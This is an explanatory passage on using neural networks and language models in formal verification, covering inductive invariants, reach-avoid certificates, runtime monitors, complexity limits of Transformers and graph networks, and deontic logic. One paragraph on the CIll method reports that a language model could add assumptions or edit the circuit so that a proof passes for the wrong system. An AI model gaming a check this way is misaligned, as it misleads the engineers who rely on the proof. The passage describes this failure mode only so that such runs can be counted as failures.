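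Many of the lemmas were useless. In the setup with repeated feedback, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced 6,251 lemmas, and about a third were inductive on their own. The model still solved 94 of 109 tasks, and six models together solved 98. Some of the tasks appeared, exactly or in a variant, among the worked examples in the prompts. Excluding those tasks, at least one configuration solved 84% of the rest.

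Peled and colleagues also selected 31 tasks that at least one of three established tools had failed to prove within ten minutes. With an hour per task, the language models solved 27 of them. But at least one of the three tools solved 30 of the 31 within an hour, so an engineer running all three would have gained little from the language models on these tasks.

Su and colleagues give an example of what a language model can contribute. A circuit adds three numbers in two orders. One half stores *r₁* = *a* + *b* and *r₂* = *c*, the other stores *r₃* = *a* + *c* and *r₄* = *b*, and one step later the circuit computes *d₁* = *r₁* + *r₂* and *d₂* = *r₃* + *r₄*. The property *d₁* = *d₂* is true but not inductive, because it does not constrain the four *r* values that determine the next *d₁* and *d₂*. Adding the statement *r₁* + *r₂* = *r₃* + *r₄* completes the proof. This statement takes one line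 in the circuit's own language, but a tool that describes states bit by bit, without auxiliary variables, needs a number of clauses that grows exponentially with the width of the numbers.

The CIll method gives the language model each counterexample to induction and prompts it for a statement that excludes the counterexample. Peled and colleagues found that adding counterexamples made their models perform worse, possibly because the messages became much longer. CIll first removes irrelevant signals from the counterexample and lets the model look up the signals it needs.

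Su and colleagues tested CIll on 76 checks of three processor designs that none of their three exact engines had solved within five hours. CIll proved 43, one of them after the time limit. These included eight multiplication and division checks in which simpler operations replace the real arithmetic, but CIll failed when the real arithmetic was used. It also failed on all 33 checks of a processor that handles one bit at a time, where even the shortest counterexamples can take nearly 100 cycles.

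The language model in CIll writes its statements into the circuit's source code, so it could also add an assumption that excludes behaviours violating the property, or edit the circuit to remove them. The solver would then correctly prove something about the wrong system. An exact check prevents false passes only if whatever proposes the proof cannot change the system or add assumptions, so Su and colleagues count a run as failed if the model does either.

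Both of these methods prove only safety properties. Similar pairings of a network with an exact check serve other purposes:

- In *NeuroAbs* (2026), a language model proposes simplified versions of circuit statements, and Z3 checks that each one still allows everything the original allows. A proof for the simplified circuit then holds for the original too.
- In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a language model writes the whole circuit from its specification, and a model checker returns a counterexample if the circuit is wrong.
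- Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, use networks to compute sound bounds on the probability that a random process reaches a target, which is the kind of question that PCTL formulas ask.

### What a certificate requires

The solver needs an exact description of every transition to check them all. A circuit's source code provides one. For a physical machine, or a software agent that calls outside services, someone has to write a model first, and the proof applies only to that model. The 2025 method also excludes systems with procedure calls or dynamic data structures, which rules out most ordinary software.

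The solver must also handle the system and the network together. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal verification of neural certificates done dynamically*, note that exhaustive checks of neural certificates typically have trouble scaling. The check is feasible for small networks, but some systems may need a certificate that no small network can represent.

Failure to find a certificate proves nothing about the system. The 2024 method found none for the ten VGA controller tasks, yet tool X solved all ten. A finite system that satisfies its specification always has a certificate, at worst a table with an entry for every reachable pair, which would bring back the state explosion problem. An engineer whose search fails therefore needs a separate tool to look for a violating run. CIll includes a bounded model checker for this and runs it before every proof attempt.

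## What changes when the system being checked is itself a neural network?

Unlike a circuit, a robot with a trained policy has no source code that describes every transition. At each step, the policy network turns the current state into an action, and the robot's physics turns that action into the next state. The states are real-valued, engineers know the physics only approximately, and each retraining changes the policy.

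A neural network's weights can't be read as rules. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. An exact solver has to consider these two cases separately, so it may have to check up to 2ⁿ combinations for a network with *n* units. Landers and Doryab (2023) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* that the problem is harder for a controller, because it calls the network at every step and each output affects later inputs. Checking *t* steps is like checking one network with *t*·*n* units, which raises the worst case to 2ᵗⁿ. For a network with 256 units, the worst case is about 10⁷⁷ combinations for one step and 10⁷⁷⁰ for ten.

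A certificate avoids the factor *t* because its conditions concern only one step at a time. But those conditions must hold at infinitely many states, and if the system behaves randomly, no useful function will decrease on every step.

### A certificate that falls on average

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) deals with both problems. In the systems it covers, the next state is *f*(*x*, π(*x*), *ω*), where *x* is the current state, π the policy and *ω* a random disturbance with a known distribution. The specification requires that, with probability at least *p*, the system reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe region.

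The certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale. (A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.) It is a continuous function *V*, here a neural network, that meets four conditions:

1. *V*(*x*) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. *V*(*x*) ≤ 1 in every initial state.
3. *V*(*x*) ≥ 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state.
4. For some *ε* > 0, the expected value of *V* after one step is at most *V*(*x*) − *ε* in every state outside the target where *V*(*x*) ≤ 1/(1 − *p*).

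The robot at the fork in the first section has only a few states, but the same conditions work for it. For *p* = 0.95, the threshold 1/(1 − *p*) is 20. Suppose *V* is 0 at the goal, 1 at the fork and 21 in the pit. If the robot takes the long way, the expected value of *V* after one step is 0.6 × 0 + 0.02 × 21 + 0.38 × 1 = 0.8, down from 1. Condition 4 doesn't apply in the pit, where *V* exceeds 20, so all the conditions hold and the robot reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.95. The exact probability was 0.968. If the robot takes the short way, the pit alone contributes at least 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the expected value, while *V* at the fork can be at most 1. The expected value therefore can't fall, and no certificate exists. This is the correct result, because the short way succeeds with probability 0.9, which is below 0.95.

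The bound holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts with 1 coin, can't go into debt and never has favourable odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins. If the chance were higher, the gambler's average wealth would exceed 1 coin. Likewise, the probability that *V* ever reaches 1/(1 − *p*) is at most 1 − *p*, and the system cannot enter the unsafe region unless *V* reaches that threshold. The *ε* in condition 4 prevents the run from continuing forever without reaching either the target or the threshold, since *V* is never negative and so cannot keep falling by *ε* on average. The run therefore reaches one of them with probability 1, and it reaches the target first with probability at least *p*.

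The method cannot certify *p* = 1 if there is an unsafe region, because 1/(1 − *p*) is then undefined.

### From grid points to every state

The last layer of the certificate network outputs only positive numbers, so condition 1 always holds. For conditions 2 and 3, the verifier divides the initial and unsafe regions into cells and uses interval arithmetic. For each cell, it passes a lower and an upper limit for each variable through the network, layer by layer, to get limits on *V* for the whole cell.

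Condition 4 is harder because it involves both networks and an average over the disturbances. Žikelić and colleagues check a stricter version of it at the points of a grid, then use Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the states in between. If a function has Lipschitz constant *L*, moving its input by a distance *d* changes its output by at most *L*·*d*.

Suppose every state is within a distance *τ* of a grid point, and *V*, *f* and π have the constants *L*_V, *L*_f and *L*_π. Moving from the grid point to the state has two effects:

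- The current value of *V* can fall by at most *τL*_V.
- The action can change by at most *τL*_π, so the state and action together change by at most *τ*(1 + *L*_π). The next state then changes by at most *τL*_f(1 + *L*_π), and its value by at most *τL*_V*L*_f(1 + *L*_π).

The two effects add up to *τK*, where *K* = *L*_V(*L*_f(1 + *L*_π) + 1). If the expected value falls by more than *τK* at every relevant grid point, it also falls at every state in between, and condition 4 holds.

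For example, if *L*_V = 2, *L*_f = 1 and *L*_π = 3, then *K* = 10. On a grid with *τ* = 0.01, *V* must fall by more than 0.1 per step. If it falls by less, the verifier needs a finer grid. For a square region 3 units wide, a spacing of 0.01 gives about 90,000 grid points, and each additional variable with the same range multiplies that number by 300. Training therefore penalises large Lipschitz constants so that a coarser grid is enough.

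Learning and checking alternate, as they do for circuits, but the policy can also change, and the grid gets finer after each failed check. The program returns "unknown" if it reaches its time limit, which was three hours in the experiments.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three control tasks, each with two state variables. Both networks have two hidden layers of 128 units. The table gives the highest probability they could certify after 100 or 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning.

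| Task | 100 rounds, then policy and certificate trained together | 20 rounds, policy then fixed | 20 rounds, then both trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with two variables | 93.3% | none | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | none | none |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | none | 80.9% |

These are lower bounds, so the true probabilities may be higher. An older type of certificate, which ignores the unsafe region during training, gave 83.4% for the linear system, 47.9% for the pendulum and nothing for collision avoidance.

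The last two columns show whether the method can repair a poor policy, which it did for two of the three tasks. On the linear system, the repaired policy got a higher figure than the policy with more initial training, so the results also depend on chance in the search.

After the policy is retrained, the old certificate may still be valid. Only condition 4 depends on the policy, so the verifier needs to recheck only that condition, but over the whole grid.

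### Bounds that hold whatever the network predicts

A candidate supermartingale provides no guarantee until it passes the check. By contrast, *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) uses a second network whose every output gives a valid bound, even if a loose one. The paper applies this method to image classifiers, with the specification that no small change to the pixels changes the label. The bound limits how badly any such change could violate the specification.

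For example, suppose a small network has an input *x* between −1 and 1, two hidden units *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and an output *a* + *b*. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The output equals the absolute value of *x*, so its true maximum is 1 and the specification holds. Interval arithmetic bounds *a* and *b* separately, at 1 each, without accounting for the fact that they can't both be 1 for the same *x*. It therefore shows only that the output is at most 2, which doesn't prove the specification.

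The dual method also lets *a* and *b* vary freely between 0 and 1, but adds a term for each that depends on how far it departs from its real value. A number *t*, called a dual variable, sets the size of these terms. The bound is the maximum of

*a* + *b* − *t*(*a* − max(0, *x*)) − *t*(*b* − max(0, −*x*)) = (1 − *t*)(*a* + *b*) + *t*|*x*|

over all permitted *a*, *b* and *x*.

| Predicted *t* | Bound on the output | Proves that the output is at most 1.5? |
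|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | no |
| 0 | 2 | no |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes |

No value of *t* can give a bound below the true maximum, a property called weak duality. When *a* and *b* have their real values, both extra terms are zero and the expression equals the real output. The maximum also covers many impossible cases, which can only raise it. A prediction of 0 for *t* gives the same loose bound as interval arithmetic. The best value is 1, but 0.8 is good enough.

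A real network has many dual variables, and their best values differ from image to image. Finding them by optimisation for every training image is slow, so Dvijotham and colleagues train a verifier network to predict them from the classifier's activations. They train the classifier at the same time, both to label images correctly and to make the bound small. A badly trained verifier network produces loose bounds that prove little, but it cannot cause a false pass.

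On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier mislabelled 1.20% of the unaltered test images and 2.87% under the strongest attack available, and the bound proved that no attack could raise the error above 4.44%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with changes of up to 0.03, the three figures were 51.36%, 67.28% and 73.33%. An ordinary classifier of similar design mislabelled only 26.27% of the unaltered photographs, so obtaining the guarantee nearly doubled the error rate on them.

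The learned predictions contributed less than the paper's title suggests. In a direct comparison, a verifier that always predicted zero gave error bounds of 5.00% on MNIST and 72.21% on CIFAR-10, against 4.44% and 70.79% for the best learned verifier. Most of the benefit seems to come from training the classifier to suit the bound. For a classifier trained only to resist attacks, the best provable error bound on MNIST was 100%, although the strongest attack raised its error to only 4.66%.

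The proof for each test image covers every permitted change to that image, but the error rate for new images is still a statistical estimate from a finite test. The specification also covers only one call of the network, while a controller's errors can build up over many calls.

### Exact checking on a known MDP

If the environment is a finite MDP with known transition probabilities, the network's internal structure no longer matters. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, only need to run the policy at each state and record how likely it is to choose each action. Starting from the initial state, their program follows every action that has a probability above zero, and repeats this for each new state. The probability of moving from *s* to *s′* is

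Σₐ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) π(*a* | *s*),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy picks action *a* in state *s*. For example, if the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to *s′* with probability 0.2, that action contributes 0.06. The result is a Markov chain, which the exact model checker Storm then checks against a PCTL formula.

Gross and Spieker tested policies for three simple games, with networks of two layers and up to 1,024 neurons.

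| Game and event | States | Transitions | Time | Probability | Probability if the policy always takes its likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 496 | 2,000 | 11 s | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1,313 s | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 15,625 | 892,165 | 1,325 s | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The last column comes from an earlier shortcut that follows only the most probable action in each state. For Crazy Climber, the shortcut shows no risk of collision, while the policy as trained, which samples its actions, is certain to collide eventually. Checking the simplified policy would therefore wrongly clear the trained one for deployment.

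Almost all the time goes into building the Markov chain. Building and checking the whole environment without the policy took two seconds or less for each game, so the slow part is presumably running the network at every state. This step takes longer as the number of states grows, and it must be repeated whenever the policy is retrained. The method also requires discrete states and actions, and a policy with no memory of earlier states.

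*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends the approach to text. Each state is a piece of text, and each transition adds a token, which is a word or other small unit of text. A language model can choose from thousands of tokens at every step, so the program keeps only the few most likely, for example until they cover 90% of the probability, with a maximum of three. It combines the rest into a single final state and doesn't explore them. The results are exact for this reduced process but not for the language model. If the kept tokens cover 90% at every step, then after ten tokens the explored texts cover 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total probability. The program could then report a zero probability of biased text without having examined the other 65%.

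### How far certificates reach in 2026

Certificates with a full proof still cover only a few variables. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) presents a method for training controllers and certificates for systems with continuous random noise. It certified a reach-avoid probability of 0.95 in every case study, including a three-variable system that is chaotic even without noise. The method outperformed earlier ones but was limited to five variables. The learned reachability networks described earlier handled 80 variables, but without a proof.

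Rounding error can also break soundness on real hardware, where the processor rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact.

The gap between the model and the real system is larger. Žikelić and colleagues assume that the function *f*, its Lipschitz constant and the distribution of the disturbances are known. If a robot's wheels slip more often than the model assumes, the certificate may no longer apply. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor that watches the deployed system and raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the certificate no longer holds.

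In one example, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01. In the model, it slips back by 0.01 with probability 1/4 and otherwise moves forwards, so its distance to the target falls by 0.005 per step on average. This distance is the certificate. Because the model allows slips, a single slip does not prove that the robot is deviating from the model.

The monitor therefore bets against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on a slip at each step. With one possible stake, every slip multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and every forward step multiplies it by 0.9. If the slip probability is 1/4, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. The gambler's inequality then applies again, so if the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. If a slope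 raises the slip probability to 1/2, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 40 steps.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed violations. The monitor observes a single run, so it cannot detect a problem in states the run never visits. An alarm also doesn't mean the system will violate its specification. For example, with a slip probability of 0.3, the certificate's condition fails, but the distance still falls by 0.004 per step on average and the robot reaches the target.

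An engineer can retrain the policy after an alarm, but a new proof requires a more accurate model. The engineer can also leave the policy unproven and restrict what it can do. Landers and Doryab describe Revel, a method that pairs the neural policy with a simple backup policy and an inductive invariant used to prove the backup policy safe. Before each action, a monitor calculates every state the action could lead to under worst-case assumptions about the environment. If all those states are inside the invariant, the system takes the neural policy's action. Otherwise, it takes the backup action. Because the proof covers only the backup policy and the invariant, the neural policy can be any size and can change during training. The proof holds as long as the real environment stays within the worst-case assumptions.

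## What does the theory of computation rule out?

A larger network and more data may remove a learned checker's remaining errors, depending on whether any network of its kind can represent the exact answer, whether training can find the right weights, and whether anyone can confirm that it did. Most of the theory concerns what networks can represent. A trained network is itself an algorithm, so it cannot solve a problem that no algorithm can solve.

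### How hard the exact problem is

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, such as *n*² bits for an input of length *n*, however long it takes. Sistla and Clarke proved in the 1980s that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for all LTL instances would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE fast. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The difficulty comes from the formula, because its automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula itself. For a fixed formula, the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

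No general algorithm can decide whether a hybrid automaton ever enters a given mode, because a hybrid automaton can simulate any computer program. A real variable can store a whole number *n* as 2⁻ⁿ. A reset that halves the variable adds one to *n*, a reset that doubles it subtracts one, and a guard can test whether *n* is zero by checking whether the variable equals 1. Two such counters and a finite set of modes are enough to run any program. An algorithm that decided whether the automaton ever enters its "finished" mode would therefore decide whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The problem remains undecidable even with a time limit, because the automaton can make each step take half as long as the one before and so fit any number of steps into one second.

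Even for a single automaton, it is sometimes impossible for any network to label every state correctly. This happens when the automaton imitates a program that can run every other program, because its starting state then encodes the program to run. Phan and colleagues note that reachability is decidable only for fairly restrictive classes of hybrid automata.

### What a Transformer can decide in one pass

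A Transformer that answers immediately passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, which makes training fast but limits how many steps can build on earlier ones. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that such a network can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. "Uniform" means that one algorithm with little memory can write out the circuit for every input length. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens, which is enough to point to any position in the input.

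The relevant classes form a chain in which each contains the one before:

TC⁰ ⊆ LOGSPACE ⊆ PTIME ⊆ PSPACE

LOGSPACE allows only about log *n* bits of working memory, and PTIME allows polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that nobody has proved TC⁰ to be smaller than PTIME. But LOGSPACE is smaller than PSPACE by the space hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that algorithms with substantially more memory can solve more problems. If a one-pass Transformer could decide every LTL instance, a PSPACE-complete problem would be in LOGSPACE, and so would all of PSPACE. That contradicts the theorem, so no one-pass Transformer can decide every LTL instance.

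This conclusion does not depend on an unproved conjecture, but many similar claims do. Merrill and Sabharwal show that one-pass Transformers cannot solve all systems of linear equations if TC⁰ differs from PTIME. They also show that these Transformers cannot decide satisfiability for every propositional formula if TC⁰ differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that one-pass Transformers cannot decide whether one state of an explicitly listed system can reach another. The LTL result covers a single network that handles inputs of every length. Nobody has proved that networks of polynomial size would fail if engineers could build an unrelated network for each length.

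### What reasoning steps add

Chain of thought lets a Transformer write intermediate text before it answers. Each new token passes through all the layers, and later steps can read it, so the number of consecutive operations is no longer fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that how much power this adds depends heavily on the number of steps. The table combines their results with those that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey.

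| Steps for an input of *n* tokens | What the Transformer can decide | Every LTL instance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most uniform TC⁰ | no, proved |
| About log *n* | at most LOGSPACE | no, proved |
| Any polynomial number, such as *n*² | exactly PTIME | no, unless PTIME = PSPACE |
| Unlimited | anything an algorithm can decide | yes, but the number of steps may grow exponentially |

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that Transformers can solve more problems when allowed even slightly more chain-of-thought steps. For every ε > 0, they can solve some problem with about *n*^(1+ε) steps but not with about *n*. A similar theorem holds for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, but translating between Transformers and Turing machines adds steps. Applying that theorem directly would therefore only show that Transformers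 can solve more problems with *n*⁹ steps than with *n*.

Le and colleagues close this gap by padding the inputs with blank symbols. Suppose that raising the budget from *n* to *n*^(1+ε) added no computational power. A padded input is longer, so it comes with a larger budget for the same problem. The next increase, to *n*^(1+2ε), would then add no power either. Repeating the argument up to *n*⁹ would contradict the known separation.

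### What a graph network cannot see

In a graph neural network, each layer updates a node from its neighbours. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) shows that, among the node properties definable in first-order logic, networks with a fixed number of layers can express exactly those definable in graded modal logic. Modal logic has an operator ◇, where ◇*p* means that *p* holds at some neighbour. The graded version can also count, so ◇₂*p* means that *p* holds at two or more neighbours.

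Each layer can evaluate one more level of nesting. If neighbours are the states one transition ahead, ◇◇◇unsafe means that an unsafe state is three transitions away, and three layers are enough to check it. Ordinary reachability sets no limit on that distance. In a chain of ten transitions that ends in an unsafe state, the first state's list of numbers after three layers depends only on the first four states, so it would be the same if the chain ended in a harmless state.

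A checker that averages the lists of all nodes, as OCTAL does, can detect an unsafe state anywhere in the system, but it may not detect whether a run can reach that state. Suppose two systems each consist of two separate chains of ten transitions, and only the first chain in each system begins in an initial state.

| | First chain ends in | Second chain ends in | G ¬unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | an unsafe state | a harmless state | violated |
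| System B | a harmless state | an unsafe state | satisfied |

No state is within three links of both ends of its chain, so a state near the beginning has the same surroundings in both systems, as does a state near either kind of ending. Each list therefore occurs equally often in both systems, so their averages are equal and the network must give both the same verdict. Adding layers can help with chains of this length, but with longer chains the network again can't distinguish the two systems.

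OCTAL adds links between each transition and the variables it shares with the formula, so two transitions at opposite ends of a system may be only two links apart. These links do not distinguish A from B, because the formula's variables have the same kinds of neighbours in both. OCTAL's encoding also includes the numbers of the states that each transition joins, which could distinguish A from B. But state numbers are arbitrary, so renumbering the states can change the network's verdict even though the correct verdict stays the same.

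A global readout gives every node a summary of the whole graph at each layer. Barceló and colleagues showed that this lets the networks express all of FOC₂, a version of first-order logic with two variables and counting. Hauke and Wałęga, in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Can Express Logical Classifiers Beyond the Logic C2*, found that such networks can also express some logical classifiers that FOC₂ cannot. But systems A and B also produce the same summaries, so a readout does not distinguish them.

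### Repeating a layer until nothing changes

A recurrent graph network applies the same layer as often as necessary, which removes the limit on distance. To decide reachability, it can give unsafe states the value 1 and all others 0, then repeatedly replace each state's value with

min(1, own value + highest value among its successors).

In system A, the 1 moves back one transition per round and reaches the initial state after ten rounds. In system B, it moves back along the other chain, and the initial state stays at 0.

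The modal μ-calculus adds this kind of repetition to modal logic. *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus* (Bollen, Van den Bussche and colleagues, 2025) proves that recurrent GNNs can express every formula of its graded version. The network is not given the number of states in the system, so the paper adds a halting signal to determine when it stops. In the paper's construction, every node shows this signal after a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the graph.

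Every LTL formula has an equivalent in the μ-calculus, so for each LTL formula there is a recurrent network that checks it correctly on every finite system. This doesn't contradict PSPACE-completeness, because each formula has its own network, whose size can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

The halting signal matters for properties that combine different kinds of repetition. *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation* (Bonet, 2026) studies networks that have no halting signal, settle on finitely many possible values, and take, for example, the highest value among a node's neighbours. Under further conditions, these networks express exactly the logical combinations of reachability and safety properties. They cannot decide whether an infinite run exists. The first state of a long path of identical states initially receives the same information in each round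 as a single state with a transition to itself. If the path is long enough, both states settle on the same value, even though only the looping state has an infinite run.

Bonet's proof also covers whether a system can reach a point from which some property *p* holds forever. If *p* is "not zero", this is the fault that G F zero forbids, so these networks cannot express the exact check for the counter specification in the first section.

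A programmer can also program a graph network instead of training it. *The μG Language for Programming Graph Neural Networks* (Belenchia, Corradini and colleagues, 2024) defines a language that builds networks from small functions on nodes. The programmer can run these functions in sequence or in parallel, choose between them with a condition, or repeat them until the result stops changing. The functions need not contain trainable weights. In earlier work, the team used μG to build a model checker for CTL, a logic with operators such as "some run eventually" and "all runs always".

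That checker is an untrained graph network, and it is correct because it carries out the exact algorithm. The network format is still useful because μG runs on TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and can use graphics processors. The checker also shows that the errors of learned graph checkers don't come from using graph networks as such.

### Why universal approximation leaves errors

Phan and colleagues justify their use of neural networks with a 1989 theorem that a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any Borel-measurable function, a very broad class, as closely as desired. They prove that the correct state classifier belongs to this class under three assumptions: the state space is closed and bounded, only rational times count, and the verdict is constant within a tiny box around each state, much as if a computer had rounded the state's values.

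A close approximation in this sense may still be wrong on a small enough share of the states. Suppose the unsafe states form a disc in the plane. A network of rectified linear units divides the plane along straight lines. If it labels a regular 100-sided polygon inscribed in the disc as unsafe, it misses about 0.066% of the unsafe states, and with 1,000 sides about 0.00066%. Adding sides can make the error as small as the engineer likes, but no finite number makes it zero. A polygon drawn around the disc would give false alarms instead of false passes, but drawing it requires knowing where the disc's border is.

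The theorem also doesn't supply the weights or guarantee that training will find them. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that very high precision might require impractically many neurons and training examples, as well as a precise learning algorithm.

### Finding the right network and confirming it

The results on Transformers and recurrent graph networks concern which networks exist. Neither Merrill and Sabharwal nor Bollen and colleagues analysed whether training can find them, and experiments give only partial evidence on that question. Barceló and colleagues trained graph networks on artificial data that followed FOC₂ formulas. Networks without a readout struggled to fit even the training data, while those with one could generalise to graphs of sizes not seen in training. A network must be able to represent a property to learn it exactly, but training may still produce one that computes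 something else.

Confirming a verdict can be as hard as the original problem. The run that proves a "violated" verdict may be too long to write down. An LTL formula of moderate length can describe a 40-bit counter, whose run repeats only after about a trillion (2⁴⁰) steps. For a "satisfied" verdict, a certificate network can serve as proof if it is small enough to check. If every correct circuit had a certificate of polynomial size, guessing a certificate and searching once for a violated condition would solve every problem in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists doubt this is possible, so some correct circuits probably have no small certificate.

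Some networks allow a more direct check. Bonet gives conditions that anyone can verify from the weights, for example that the network takes the highest neighbouring value and that certain weights are not negative. A network that meets all the conditions can be translated into a logical formula. Bonet compiled 13 properties into networks and back into logic, and found no discrepancy in 9,960 tests on random graphs. But these networks came from a compiler, and ordinary training may not produce weights that meet the conditions.

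### Are practical problems easier?

Worst-case results are weak evidence about typical cases. Engineers usually write short formulas, and for a formula of ten symbols even an exponential factor such as 2¹⁰ is only about a thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their limits apply only to sufficiently large inputs, so a Transformer may still solve small instances of a hard problem. Learned methods can also succeed where an exact tool is slow, as Hahn and colleagues' network did on most of the formulas that Spot had failed to solve.

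Checking can be hard even when the formula is short, because engineers also describe systems compactly. Deciding from a circuit's description whether it can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete, even for a specification as simple as G ¬unsafe. Many real circuits have a regular structure that makes them much easier to check, but exact tools exploit the same structure, so a learned checker has little to add on the easiest cases.

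An exact tool runs out of time or memory on a hard case, so the engineer knows the question is still open. A learned checker takes about as long as it does on an easy case and returns a verdict as usual. High accuracy on past designs is evidence about similar designs, but no general test can quickly show whether a new design is one of the easy ones.

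## What does deontic logic express that temporal logic does not?

The formulas in the previous sections describe what a system does or how likely it is to do it. Laws, traffic rules and ethical guidelines concern what someone ought to do, may do or must not do. Deontic logic is the family of logics for such statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* credits Georg Henrik von Wright with establishing it as a branch of symbolic logic in 1951. Ernst Mally had published an earlier system in 1926, but it had a serious flaw because it made what ought to be the case equivalent to what is the case.

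### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The basic operator is O, and O*p* means that *p* is obligatory. Prohibition and permission follow from it:

- *p* is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, O¬*p*.
- *p* is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, ¬O¬*p*.

Standard deontic logic defines the obligation operator O using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For each world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that nothing in them violates its obligations. O*p* is true if *p* holds in every acceptable world, and *p* is permitted if it holds in at least one.

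In *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, Shea-Blymyer (2021) uses the example of a car that ought to stop at a stop sign. Suppose the car drives through the sign in the actual world. There are two acceptable worlds, and the car stops in both but has its radio on in only one. Stopping is then obligatory, driving through is forbidden, and the radio may be on or off.

In deontic logic, the actual world need not be one of the acceptable worlds. The LTL formula G (sign ⇒ stop) means that the car always stops at signs, so a single run in which it doesn't stop makes the formula false. The deontic formula O stop means that the car ought to stop, and it remains true even when the car drives through. O stop and ¬stop are therefore consistent, and together they describe a violation.

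Standard deontic logic also requires the acceptability relation to be serial, meaning that every world has at least one acceptable world. This rules out conflicting obligations. If O*p* and O¬*p* were both true, then *p* and ¬*p* would both hold in at least one acceptable world, which is impossible. The corresponding axiom, D, is O*p* ⇒ ¬O¬*p*. Without seriality, a world could have no acceptable worlds, and everything would then be obligatory there, including both *p* and ¬*p*.

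Someone may promise one friend to attend a meeting and promise another to stay away. The two promises seem to create conflicting obligations, but standard deontic logic treats the pair as a contradiction.

### The fence example

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once someone has violated another obligation. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, illustrate this with the rules for a holiday cottage:

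1. The cottage must not have a fence.
2. If the cottage does have a fence, the fence must be white.
3. The cottage has a fence.

These rules are easy to understand and don't contradict each other. The natural translation is O¬fence, fence ⇒ O white, and fence, where "white" means that there is a white fence. The second and third statements imply O white. A white fence is a fence, so O white implies O fence. Axiom D doesn't allow both O fence and O¬fence, so the translation is inconsistent.

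Moving the operator to the front of the second rule, O(fence ⇒ white), removes the contradiction but also the rule's content. No acceptable world has a fence, so "if there is a fence, it is white" is true in all of them, and so is "if there is a fence, it is purple".

One solution is to give up the step from O white to O fence. That step relies on the general principle that if *p* implies *q*, then O*p* implies O*q*. The principle has other odd results. For example, an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. Prakken and Sergot still want to keep some form of the principle, because someone who must not kill should be able to conclude that they must not kill by strangling.

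They attribute the problem to dividing worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. All worlds with a fence are unacceptable, so the logic cannot represent a white fence as better than a purple one. A dyadic deontic logic solves this by ranking the worlds. O¬fence means that the best worlds overall have no fence, and O(white | fence) means that the best worlds with a fence have a white one, so both can be true.

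A ranking of worlds alone does not settle which primary obligations still apply after a violation. Suppose that killing and offering cigarettes are both forbidden, and someone adds the rule "if you kill, offer a cigarette first". Prakken and Sergot point out that whether this rule conflicts with the ban on offering them depends on whether the ban still applies to killers. They conclude that dyadic logics of this type need extending.

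### How much can temporal logic encode?

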